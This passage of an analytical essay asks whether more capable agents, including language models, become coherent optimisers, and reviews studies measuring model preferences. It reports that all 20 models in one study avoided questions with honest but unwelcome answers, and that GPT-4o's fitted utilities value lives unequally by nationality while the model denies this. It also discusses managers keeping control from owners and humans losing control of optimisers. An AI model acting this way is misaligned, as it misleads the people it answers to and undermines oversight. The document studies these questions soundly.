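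If all three preferences had a strength of 4, three rankings would tie, each with a different option at the top. Near-ties are almost as bad. With strengths of 4.1, 4 and 3.9, an error of a fifth of a tonne in measuring one of them could put the school first instead of the marsh.

With more options, one preference can belong to several cycles. Suppose the schoolteacher, with her original strengths of 5, 4 and 3, also considers a library. She prefers the clinic to the library by 4 and the library to the marsh by 3, and has no view about the library and the school. Her preference for the marsh over the clinic now belongs to two cycles. Reversing the weakest preference in each cycle keeps the marsh on top, but the reversed preferences have a total strength of 3 + 3 = 6. Reversing her preference for the marsh over the clinic breaks both cycles, and that preference has a strength of only 5. The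 clinic then comes first and the marsh last. So if she minimises the total strength of the preferences she reverses, adding the library moves the marsh from the top to the bottom, even though the library comes first in neither ranking.

Computer scientists call repairing inconsistent preferences with as little change as possible the *minimum feedback arc set* problem. In a diagram of the agent's preferences, an arrow runs from each option to every option the agent likes less, and each arrow has the strength of that preference. The problem is to find the arrows with the smallest total strength whose removal leaves no cycles. An agent with three options can check all six possible rankings, but 20 options have about 2.4 billion billion.

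*Tournament Ranking* (Song, Yang and Zang, 2026) describes the same problem as ranking players so that as few as possible rank above someone who beat them. This is NP-hard even if every player has played every other, so no known method solves every case in a reasonable time as the number of players grows, and most computer scientists think none exists. *Learning to Order Things* proves that the problem can be just as hard when the preferences come from combining several orderings that each sort the options into only three levels.

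This difficulty hardly matters on the efficiency reading, since any ranking ends the cycle and the schoolteacher can write one down in a minute. It matters more on the target reading, where she wants the ranking that best fits her preferences. Song and colleagues note that when the agent has compared every pair, practical methods can get arbitrarily close to the lowest cost. But two rankings with almost the same cost can have different options at the top, and a strong optimiser will pursue whichever option is ranked first.

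She could also use an easier method, which adjusts the strengths of her preferences instead of reversing any. The strengths around her original cycle add up to 12, but differences in value around a loop must add up to zero. If she subtracts 4 from each, she gets 1, 0 and −1. The marsh is then worth one tonne more than either the clinic or the school, so it still comes first, but she no longer prefers the clinic to the school. This amounts to fitting values by least squares, which a computer can do quickly even for thousands of options.

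### Are the repaired preferences still hers?

Some economists treat the consistent ranking closest to a person's choices as a guide to what is good for that person. Apesteguia and Ballester (2015), in *A Measure of Rationality and Welfare*, use this ranking to measure how much welfare the person loses through inconsistent choices. This works well if most choices reflect what the person wants and the rest are slips. But if the schoolteacher usually picks the clinic because the doctor is in the room, the closest ranking will contain the same mistake.

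It would be better evidence if she endorsed the repair herself. In *When Choices Are Mistakes*, Nielsen and Rehbeck (2022) asked people which axioms they wanted their decisions to satisfy, then had them choose between lotteries. Participants could reconsider choices that broke an axiom they had endorsed. Many wanted to follow the axioms and revised their choices to fit, which is a good reason to regard the consistent choices as their own.

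*Axiom Preferences and Choice Mistakes under Risk* (2026) points out that other people may consider their violations of the axioms rational and keep them, in which case expected utility may be the wrong standard for them. It says that only a handful of experiments have addressed this question, and that the two main approaches both involve some kind of "education" or "preaching". Someone who has just heard an explanation of an axiom may revise a choice to please the experimenter.

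Grace doubts that there is a well-defined right way for an agent to correct incoherent preferences, but she expects the corrected agent to be much like the original. For example, a creature that is indifferent to buying a red ball at any price between ten and fifteen blue ones will probably settle on a price of about twelve, and is much less likely to start wanting to ride a dolphin. This is plausible when the conflict is over a price, since every price in the range is a small change. But in the schoolteacher's cycle, small changes can lead to very different valleys.

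### Agreement between conflicting selves

A forum commenter compared an agent with changing goals to a group of agents fighting over resources. In the commenter's example, Alice turns into a werewolf at every full moon. Human-Alice keeps turning a switch on and werewolf-Alice keeps turning it off, and both use up resources doing so. Human-Alice might chain the werewolf up, find a cure or brainwash it. But the two could instead agree to become a single agent whose goal is a compromise between theirs. The schoolteacher's Monday and Friday selves have the same reason to agree, since one opens clinics that the other closes.

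The commenter pointed out that an agent can want a stable goal without already having one. Its successive selves can all agree that a stable goal would be best, even though each would like its own goal to be the one chosen.

Suppose Alice's human and werewolf selves have 100 tonnes of stone, and each values stone in proportion to how much it gets. A fight for permanent control would use up 20 tonnes, and the human would win nine times in ten. On average, fighting would leave the human with 72 tonnes and the werewolf with 8. Both would do better if they agreed that the human gets 80 tonnes and the werewolf gets 20. Whenever a fight would waste something, an agreement can make both sides better off, but the terms depend on who would be likely to win. The compromise may therefore be a poor guide to what Alice would want if she thought calmly about both goals.

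Some changes of preference don't involve a conflict. Another commenter gave the example of a nine-year-old boy who isn't interested in girls but probably will be in a few years. The boy doesn't need to fight or bargain with his older self. The commenter would count the process that changes the boy's tastes as part of his utility function.

The commenter who described engineers discarding bad training runs raised an objection from politics. If coherence is so useful, rival parties should join forces to create a system with one consistent aim, whatever that aim is, but nobody seems to want this. Suppose each of two parties values deadlock at 2 points, its own programme at 10 and its rival's at −10. A coin toss for permanent power would be worth 0 to each party on average, so both would prefer deadlock.

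A mixed programme worth 4 points to each party would be better than deadlock, and parties sometimes agree on one when they form a coalition. So the objection shows that conflicting parts won't welcome every coherent goal, but they may still accept one that leaves them all better off. Even then, like the birdwatcher and the doctor, they may fail to agree on terms or keep to them. Parts of one machine might find both easier than political parties do, if they can inspect each other and change the code they share.

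### Building a separate optimiser

In *Is “Strong Coherence” Anti-Natural?* (2023), DragonGod asks whether readers would take a pill that turned them into expected-utility maximisers, and answers "I most emphatically would not." DragonGod thinks human values are complex and fragile, so replacing them with a single fixed utility function would destroy most of what a person cares about. A commenter on DragonGod's earlier post, *Contra “Strong Coherence”*, replied that agents with changeable values could stay as they are and still build separate optimisers with fixed goals.

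The schoolteacher could hire a manager who always trades marsh for clinics at the same rate, while she keeps changing her mind about friends, opera and where to spend the summer. She could try him out on the quarry first and dismiss him if she dislikes the results. If she changed her own preferences instead, she would judge the results by the new ones, so she might not notice what she had lost.

The optimiser's fixed goal can be about values that change. One commenter suggested that strong optimisers could act like laws of nature for many separate civilisations. They would use matter and energy as efficiently as possible to support the civilisations, and limit how badly things could go wrong in each. Their goals could refer to whatever the inhabitants came to value. On this view, the people with changing values are what matters, and the optimisers are only tools for giving them a place to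 live.

To give her manager a goal like this, the schoolteacher has to decide whose wishes count and what he should do when they conflict. If her own wishes run in a cycle, he needs a rule for breaking it, so the problem of repairing inconsistent preferences remains. She also has to stop him from changing what people want, or he could satisfy everyone by persuading them to want only gravel. If she leaves anything out, he may pursue the wrong target and endanger the valley.

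She must also be able to build an agent that pursues her chosen goal. DragonGod argues that people can program utility maximisers for simple virtual worlds but can't design capable ones for the real world, because they know how to produce sophisticated intelligence only through searches such as training. The commenter on *Contra "Strong Coherence"* answered that people can always put a mind inside a loop that evaluates its plans against a fixed goal. The commenter said this would be inefficient at first, and a very bad idea for most goals, but that people could make it efficient with enough determination.

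Soares also expects the first minds humanity makes to be "a terrible spaghetti-code mess" with no clearly separate goal. He thinks that giving a mind something like a "goal slot" that stays stable while it reflects would take a mastery of cognition that people are very unlikely to gain just by trying to build one. He says that when he asks how to build an AI that single-mindedly makes diamonds, people suggest training methods that might make it care a little about diamonds in some situations. An agent managing a galaxy would need a much more dependable goal.

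The commenter who compared optimisers to laws of nature warned that agents with changeable values might build strong optimisers, lose control of them and lose everything they value. The forecast in step 5 would then come true even though the agents had no good reason to build the optimisers.

### Does an incoherent agent have a reason to change?

Only the first of Grace's three routes to coherence depends on the agent's own reasons. She asked whether an incoherent agent has more reason to become coherent than to become less coherent. Suppose an agent is indifferent between an apple and $1, and also between an apple and $2. It will exchange two apples for $2, and then the $2 for one apple. It has lost an apple through trades it didn't mind, so by its own valuations one apple is as good as two.

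This indifference spreads to other goods. If a loaf of bread is worth $2 to the agent, then it is worth both one apple and two apples. The agent may end up indifferent between almost everything, including being more coherent and being less coherent. The diner with cyclic tastes raises a similar puzzle. She lost a penny through swaps she didn't object to, so it is unclear why she should give weight to the lost penny and not to the swaps.

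One answer is that some preferences aren't part of the conflict. However the diner ranks the toppings, she would rather have a slice and a penny than the same slice alone. The schoolteacher's Monday and Friday selves disagree about how much marsh a clinic is worth, but neither wants to lose marsh for nothing. The round trip is a loss however they settle their disagreement, so they have a shared reason to avoid it. This answer doesn't work for an agent that takes its chains of trades as seriously as its direct comparisons, because it would be indifferent between one apple and two. Grace observes that slightly incoherent people don't seem to think like this, and has the impression that people become more coherent over time.

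An agent's makers or owners can have a reason to change it even if the agent sees none. Grace points out that if someone refuses to pay $13 for a red ball and their AI buys one for $15 because it is Tuesday, the two of them together could have done better. The AI may be coherent and just like balls more on Tuesdays, but its owner will still want to correct it. This pressure makes the AI fit its owner's preferences, so it leads to coherence only if those preferences are coherent.

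Competition, Grace's third route, is most powerful when resources can grow. Suppose two equally skilled agents reinvest everything they produce, but one wastes an extra 0.5% of its stock each year. After 1,000 years, the wasteful agent will have less than 1% of what the other has. But if each agent has a fixed stock that its rival can't take, wasting 0.5% of it once makes little difference. An agent may also fall behind while it stops to repair its preferences.

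Grace doesn't know how strong any of these pressures are. They evidently haven't made humans coherent in hundreds of thousands of years, although she notes that machines have quickly done other things that evolution took that long to achieve. Some pressures on humans may even favour incoherence. A social animal can benefit from hypocrisy, for example by praising one set of values and acting on another.

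### Values that depend on the situation

DragonGod denies that such pressures lead to strong coherence, in which an agent's final goals never change and its decisions come close to maximising the expected value of one fixed utility function over states of the world. DragonGod thinks real minds have a different kind of values, and bases this on *shard theory*, Quintin Pope and Alex Turner's account of how learning systems come to value things. In their account, rewards strengthen many separate habits of thought, or "shards", and each influences decisions most in situations like those in which it formed.

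DragonGod argues from two premises that strong coherence is "anti-natural". First, intelligent systems in the real world come from searches such as evolution and gradient descent, which produce values that depend on the situation. Second, systems with values like these won't give themselves fixed goals, because that would be a terrible choice by their present values.

One commenter on the argument thought coherence could spread from a few parts of a mind to the rest. If some parts work together towards a result while the others get in each other's way, the cooperating parts will achieve more and can win the others over. DragonGod replied that the parts have no fixed weights, because each matters more in some situations and less in others. If so, no single utility function could describe the whole mind, however long it reflected.

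The same commenter asked instead how many of the pills people would take to change their values would make them more coherent as a side effect. DragonGod had refused to take a pill just to change coherence in either direction, but would take one to weaken a drive that interfered with other values. The commenter pointed out that the second pill would also make DragonGod more coherent. Many such small changes could make an agent much more coherent without it ever deciding to become so.

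A commenter on *Contra “Strong Coherence”* took a position between these two. In their view, agents will tend to remove conflicts between the things they currently care about a lot, but they won't want to become utility maximisers in everything, since their existing preferences would oppose it. Turner has said something similar about his own values. He finds a utility function useful for making plans that don't waste resources that could have led to more dogs or diamonds, both of which he values. But using one this way doesn't give him a single utility function for every situation.

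This middle position answers much of DragonGod's objection to step 3. The schoolteacher can be lively at a wedding and solemn at a funeral without wasting anything. She needs consistent preferences only where her resources can move from one use to another, as stone can between her two villages. Shard theory doesn't show that agents like her would refuse to become consistent there.

Soares accepts that early AI systems will be muddled, but he believes that a fully superintelligent system will have resolved many of its internal conflicts and will at least behave as if it has one particular goal. He presented this as his opinion rather than arguing for it, so it adds little evidence. He also thinks that what the system eventually does will depend on the details of how it reflects and resolves its conflicts, much as the marsh's place in the schoolteacher's ranking depended on whether she considered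 a library.

A commenter on Soares's post imagined an AI that wants to make water and then learns that water can contain either ordinary hydrogen or a heavier kind. The AI might switch back and forth between making ordinary water and heavy water, undoing its own work. Or it might decide that it had wanted only heavy water all along, or give 90% of its resources to heavy water and 10% to ordinary water. The commenter took Soares to mean only that capable agents stop undoing their own work. Another commenter replied that a system might never settle on a final goal, especially if its goal refers to what some human meant. It could then stay uncertain and avoid irreversible actions.

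### Who would be in control?

Step 5 also assumes that the owners give their coherent agents real power over how to use the resources. If the schoolteacher checks every large decision and can dismiss her manager, the valley's future still depends on her changeable preferences. It depends on the manager's goal only if she gives up that control or he becomes able to keep it from her. An owner who isn't sure her agent's goal is right has good reason to prevent both.

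Competition could weaken that caution. An owner who checks everything may lose resources to a rival whose manager acts at once, and may then feel forced to supervise less. This assumes that rivals can take resources from each other, and that a coherent manager's efficiency matters more than a head start, better technology or more allies. Owners who can defend what they already have can keep supervising their managers, even if they use their resources less efficiently as a result.

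A commenter on *Contra “Strong Coherence”* expects weakly coherent AGIs, rather than humans, to build the strong optimisers. If so, humans can affect the outcome mainly through the values of those first AGIs. But those values will still matter after the AGIs build the optimisers, unless the AGIs give up control to them.

Coherent managers may also waste resources by fighting each other. If human-Alice and werewolf-Alice each built one, the two managers could keep fighting over the switch. To use most of the world's resources efficiently, the managers would also have to reach and keep agreements with each other.

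## Are more capable agents in fact more coherent?

No agent has yet managed the resources of a galaxy, but researchers have measured how consistent some capable agents are, including governments, people and language models. An agent with conflicting preferences would refute step 3 only if it also got nearly as much as possible out of its resources. A coherent agent that optimises weakly wouldn't refute it, because step 3 doesn't say that coherence is enough for strong optimisation.

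A study that tests step 3 has to measure both how consistent an agent is and how much it gets from its resources. Most studies measure only consistency. The best-known exception is a study of what the United States spends on saving lives.

### The price of a year of life

*Five-hundred life-saving interventions and their cost-effectiveness* (Tengs et al., 1995) collected estimates of what 587 measures cost for each year of life they save. Some saved more money than they cost, while others cost over $10 billion per year of life saved. The median was $42,000 overall, $19,000 for medicine, $48,000 for preventing injuries and $2.8 million for controlling toxins.

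This spread shows waste only if someone could move money to a better use. Robert, for example, was right to fund both cheap hygiene training and expensive dialysis machines. Tammy Tengs and John Graham, then at the Harvard Center for Risk Analysis, looked for better uses of the money spent on the 185 measures with national figures, and asked experts how widely each was used. Tengs describes the results in *Dying Too Soon* (1997), a report for the think tank NCPA. The measures cost $21.4 billion a year and saved about 592,000 years of life. The same money could have saved 1,230,000 years, and Tengs puts the difference at about 60,000 lives a year.

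The best plan would fund every measure that costs less than about $600,000 per year of life saved and none that costs more, so it would have a single price, as Robert's did. Actual spending followed no such price. Tengs and Graham found no relationship between how cost-effective a measure was and how widely it was used. For example, screening newborns for sickle cell anaemia cost $236 per year of life saved, while limiting radioactive emissions from phosphorus plants cost $5.4 million. By these figures, moving $45,000 from emission limits to screening would save about 190 years of life and lose about three days.

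Heinzerling (2002), in *Five-Hundred Life-Saving Interventions and Their Misuse in the Debate over Regulatory Reform*, objected that much of the money the study would reallocate was not being spent. The Environmental Protection Agency had put into force only 11 of the 90 environmental measures among the study's 185. Yet Tengs said that the study treated only 20 of the 185 as completely unused, so it must have counted at least 59 rules that were never in force as at least partly in use. Tengs replied that, according to the experts, some of these measures might be in use without a rule. Heinzerling doubts that firms would volunteer for anything so expensive. The list also contains duplicates, and the phosphorus plants appear five times.

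Another objection is that the study counts only years of life, which leaves out non-fatal illness and damage to ecosystems. It also discounts future years at 5% a year, so if a measure saves a 35-year-old who then lives to 77, the last year counts as only an eighth of a year. This makes controls on toxins look worse, because their easiest benefit to demonstrate is preventing cancer, mainly in old people. A country that cares about rivers, or about the old as much as the young, can coherently pay more per year of life for clean air than for a vaccine.

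These objections cast doubt on the claim that the money could have saved twice as many years, but some of the waste is probably real. Heinzerling reports that over half of the possible gain was in medicine and only about 5% in toxin control, though this doesn't show where the money for the gain would come from. Graham and Vaupel (1981), in *Value of a Life*, had found "striking disparities" in cost per life saved among 57 programmes. Ramsberg and Sjöberg (1997), in *The Cost-Effectiveness of Lifesaving Interventions in Sweden*, listed 165 measures, several of which saved money overall. They also discussed when the cost per life saved reveals the value someone puts on a life, which it may not if the measure has other benefits.

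If Tengs and Graham are even roughly right, one of the world's richest countries spends its money inconsistently, so capability doesn't require coherence. But the country also gets less than half the years of life it could from that money, so it isn't optimising strongly for them. This example therefore fits the efficiency reading of step 3 rather than refuting it.

People also make inconsistent choices, though the households in Echenique, Lee and Shum's study would have lost little money to someone exploiting their inconsistencies. In a 2023 survey by Jascha Sohl-Dickstein, one group of people ranked AI models, non-human beings, famous humans and organisations by intelligence, and another group ranked them by coherence. Within each category, the more intelligent ones seemed less coherent. This agrees with DragonGod's claim about humans and animals, but the rankings are only evidence of how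 the subjects appear to others. A famous scientist could seem less coherent than a worm because the scientist has more chances to be inconsistent, and those inconsistencies are often public knowledge.

### Fitting a utility function to a language model

In *Utility Engineering*, Mazeika, Yin and colleagues (2025) tested 23 language models on 500 short descriptions of possible events, such as receiving a pet parrot. They asked each model which of two events it preferred, repeated the question with the order reversed, and fitted a utility function to the answers. Because a model may answer the same question differently each time, the function gives each event a bell curve instead of a single number. If one event has a mean of 2, another has a mean of 1, and each has a variance of 0.5, the function predicts that the model will choose the first event 84% of the time.

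"Coherent" here means that a single utility function predicts the model's answers well. As models became more capable, these predictions became more accurate and preference cycles became rarer. Among the largest models, fewer than 1% of sets of three events produced a cycle, compared with 25% for random answers. The larger models also came closer to valuing a gamble at its expected utility. In open-ended questions, such as which painting to save from a fire, the largest models named the option with the highest fitted utility more than 60% of the time.

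Rarer cycles may only mean that a model answers more reliably. Suppose a model has a fixed ranking of three options and chooses the higher-ranked one in each pair with probability *p*. The chance of a cycle is then *p*(1 − *p*), which is 9% if *p* is 0.9 and about 1% if *p* is 0.99, even though the ranking is the same in both cases. An agent that follows its ranking more reliably will waste less, but it hasn't resolved any conflict between its values.

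The models in that study also did not have to carry out what they chose. In *AI Revealed Preferences*, Wang, Lobanova and colleagues (2026) therefore made 20 models perform the tasks they chose, such as answering one of two questions or starting one of two pieces of professional work. The models' scores on a published capability index ranged from 12 to 57. Again, the more capable models had stronger preferences and fewer cycles. All 20 avoided questions whose honest answers would be unwelcome to the person asking. Such a preference can be coherent even if the model's developers would not want it.

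### Does the ranking extend to new cases?

Ajayi, Chowdhury and Lazar (2026), in *Incoherent Values?*, dispute that coherence rises with capability. They took events from Mazeika and colleagues' list and wrote three better and three worse versions of each to make 100 seven-step "ladders". A ladder for the schoolteacher's valley might run from a marsh with hardly any birds to one where bitterns nest every year. They asked models to choose between each step and the same 30 other outcomes, 20 times each. As the marsh gets better, a coherent model should choose it over the clinic at least as often as before. The table shows how often models passed this test at all seven steps, with and without reasoning before answering.

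| Model | Without reasoning | With reasoning |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 Nano (smallest) | 25.3% | 58.2% |
| GPT-5.4 Mini | 54.1% | 74.3% |
| GPT-5.4 (largest) | 41.3% | 58.6% |

Reasoning helped every model, but the middle-sized one did best both with and without it. Even with reasoning, the largest model failed in about 1,240 of the 3,000 comparisons between a ladder and another outcome.

The test is strict in that one small dip is enough to fail, but a model that always chooses the marsh passes without distinguishing between the versions. The table covers only three models from one family, while Wang and colleagues compared 20 models over a wide range of capability. Both results could be right, since a model can rank a fixed list consistently and still go wrong when an item on the list changes slightly. An agent with vast unused resources would mostly compare plans nobody has thought of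 before, so the ladders are the more relevant test for step 3.

A model's choices may also depend on the order of the options and on the language and wording of the prompt. *Temporal Preference Concepts and their Functions in a Large Language Model* (2026), which covers 30 models, argues that a model whose choice changes when the options swap places is not expressing a preference. Averaging the answers from both orders hides this problem, because a model that always picks the first option then looks indifferent. *When Counterbalancing Hides the Bias* (2026) compared eight models' answers to 18 dilemmas in two languages, and between two and six answers changed with the language. *Bouba Beats Kiki, and Other Regularities in the Subjective Preferences of LLMs* (2026) found that the wording of a prompt can activate or suppress a preference. If the schoolteacher's manager were such a model, a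 developer could use one wording to offer him the clinic in exchange for the marsh, and another to offer him a smaller marsh in exchange for the clinic.

A model may also have several rankings and not always use the same one, a possibility that *Multiple latent orderings better predict language model preferences* (2026) investigates. Suppose a model uses three rankings equally often: marsh, clinic, school; clinic, school, marsh; and school, marsh, clinic. It will choose the marsh over the clinic, the clinic over the school, and the school over the marsh, each two times in three. Its usual choices form a cycle even though each ranking is coherent, so correcting any one ranking won't help. Like the schoolteacher on Monday and Friday, the model needs a way to settle conflicts between its rankings.

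### From answers to budgets

Dividing a budget is a separate test of coherence, since a model could give consistent answers about pairs of events and still divide a budget badly. *Revealed Rationality* describes a 2023 experiment in which Chen and colleagues gave GPT-3.5 budgets to allocate in four areas: risk, time, sharing with others, and food. Its average score on Afriat's efficiency index was above 0.997 in every area, so its inconsistencies wasted less than 0.3% of its budget on average. People had done worse in similar experiments.

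A score that high requires very little optimisation. *When Experimental Economics Meets Large Language Models* (2025) describes a version of the test in which the agent divides 100 points between two accounts in each of 25 rounds. The accounts convert points into payoffs at different rates, and the agent receives the payoff from one of them, chosen at random. An agent that always puts 50 points into each account, without looking at the rates, gets a perfect score, because its choices are exactly those of someone whose utility is the logarithm of the payoff. GPT-3.5 already scored so high that later models had almost no room to improve.

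According to *Revealed Rationality*, these tests used only two goods and fairly few budgets, and a later study found that models chose much less consistently when told to act as an economist or a biotechnology expert. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) also warns that the results depend on the prompt, the model, its version and the subject.

*The Innate Economic Preferences of Language Models* (2026) comes closer to a real use of resources. It examines how models choose between investment portfolios, and finds that their choices are coherent about the economic content, much like those of textbook investors. But the models often value identical portfolios differently when the labels or positions change, by enough to affect how they would allocate money. A manager with this bias might fund clinics in one village and marsh in the other because of the order of items in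 a report.

Measured preferences may also have little influence on how well a model performs tasks. *When Preferences Fail to Become Incentives* (2026) reviews evidence that they predict some of a model's advice about donations and some of its refusals, but have mixed or no effects on its task performance. If so, a model could become much more capable without any change in how coherent its stated preferences are.

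### Errors on long tasks

Managing a valley takes thousands of steps, so an agent also has to keep working towards the same thing. Hägele, Gema and colleagues (2026), in *The Hot Mess of AI*, studied whether models' errors are systematic or random. They divide error into two parts:

error = bias² + variance

Bias is the distance between the average answer and the right one, and variance is how much the answers differ from each other. Suppose the schoolteacher wants a wall 10 metres long. A builder who always makes it 12 metres has a squared bias of 4 and no variance. A builder who makes it 8 metres half the time and 12 metres the other half has no bias and a variance of 4. Hägele and colleagues define *error-incoherence* as the share of error that comes from variance, which is 0 for the first builder and 1 for the second.

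The researchers tested Claude Sonnet 4, o3-mini, o4-mini and the Qwen3 family on science and general-knowledge questions, programming tasks and questions about AI safety, usually with at least 30 attempts at each. The longer the models reasoned or the more actions they took, the larger the share of their error that came from variance (their error-incoherence). This is partly because harder questions take longer. But even on the same question, longer attempts had higher error-incoherence than shorter ones, though accuracy was about the same.

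The effect of model size depended on the task. Larger Qwen3 models had lower error-incoherence on easy questions, but on the hardest ones it stayed the same or rose, though that trend was noisy. The researchers also trained small models to imitate a program that searches for the lowest point of a simple mathematical function. As these models grew, bias fell much faster than variance, meaning that they learned the objective sooner than they learned to pursue it consistently over many steps.

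A model can improve while variance makes up a growing share of its error. If its squared bias falls from 9 to 0.5 and its variance from 3 to 1, its total error falls from 12 to 1.5, but its error-incoherence rises from 25% to 67%. Error-incoherence also has little to do with whether a utility function can represent an agent's preferences. An agent that always follows the same cycle of preferences has no variance, and an agent with perfectly coherent preferences may make only random mistakes.

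Hägele and colleagues predict that advanced AI systems will sometimes cause something like industrial accidents, and are less likely to pursue a wrong goal consistently. One of their reasons is that very few possible systems behave like optimisers of a fixed goal. But developers don't choose systems at random, so we can't infer from this how often training will produce such an optimiser. The models in their study also date from 2025, before the GPT-5.4 models in the table above.

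One finding supports the argument from unused resources. Averaging several answers to the same question divides the variance by the number of answers, and the researchers confirmed this for groups of up to 32. If an agent has a squared bias of 1 and a variance of 4, averaging 16 answers lowers its error-incoherence from 80% to 20%. An agent with plenty of idle computers can therefore use them to behave more consistently without changing its preferences. It can't average over actions it can't undo, such as draining a marsh, but it can compare many plans before it acts.

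### What would test step 3?

None of these studies of AI compares what a model gets from a large stock of resources with the most it could have got. Researchers could give a model a budget and a list of projects, as in the life-saving data, and measure how much its plan achieves and how consistently it trades one good for another. The projects would need to provide several goods, and nobody should tell the model how to weigh them, because otherwise it could follow someone else's ranking. If a model repeatedly came close to the efficient limit while its own preferences among those goods stayed in conflict, that result would refute step 3 on the efficiency reading.

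So far, the evidence bears mainly on the second of Grace's three routes, in which the process that makes agents also makes them more coherent. The falling number of cycles suggests that it does, but the ladders suggest that the improvement is uneven. The studies can't show whether an incoherent agent has a reason to change, as step 4 claims, and they can't test the forecast in step 5 because none of the models had resources to hand over to a more coherent agent.

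These results also don't support the target reading, because a good fit to a utility function doesn't show that the function would be safe to optimise. The function that Mazeika and colleagues fitted to GPT-4o implies that the model would give up about ten American lives for one Japanese life. They note that the same model may deny preferring one country's people to another's when asked directly.
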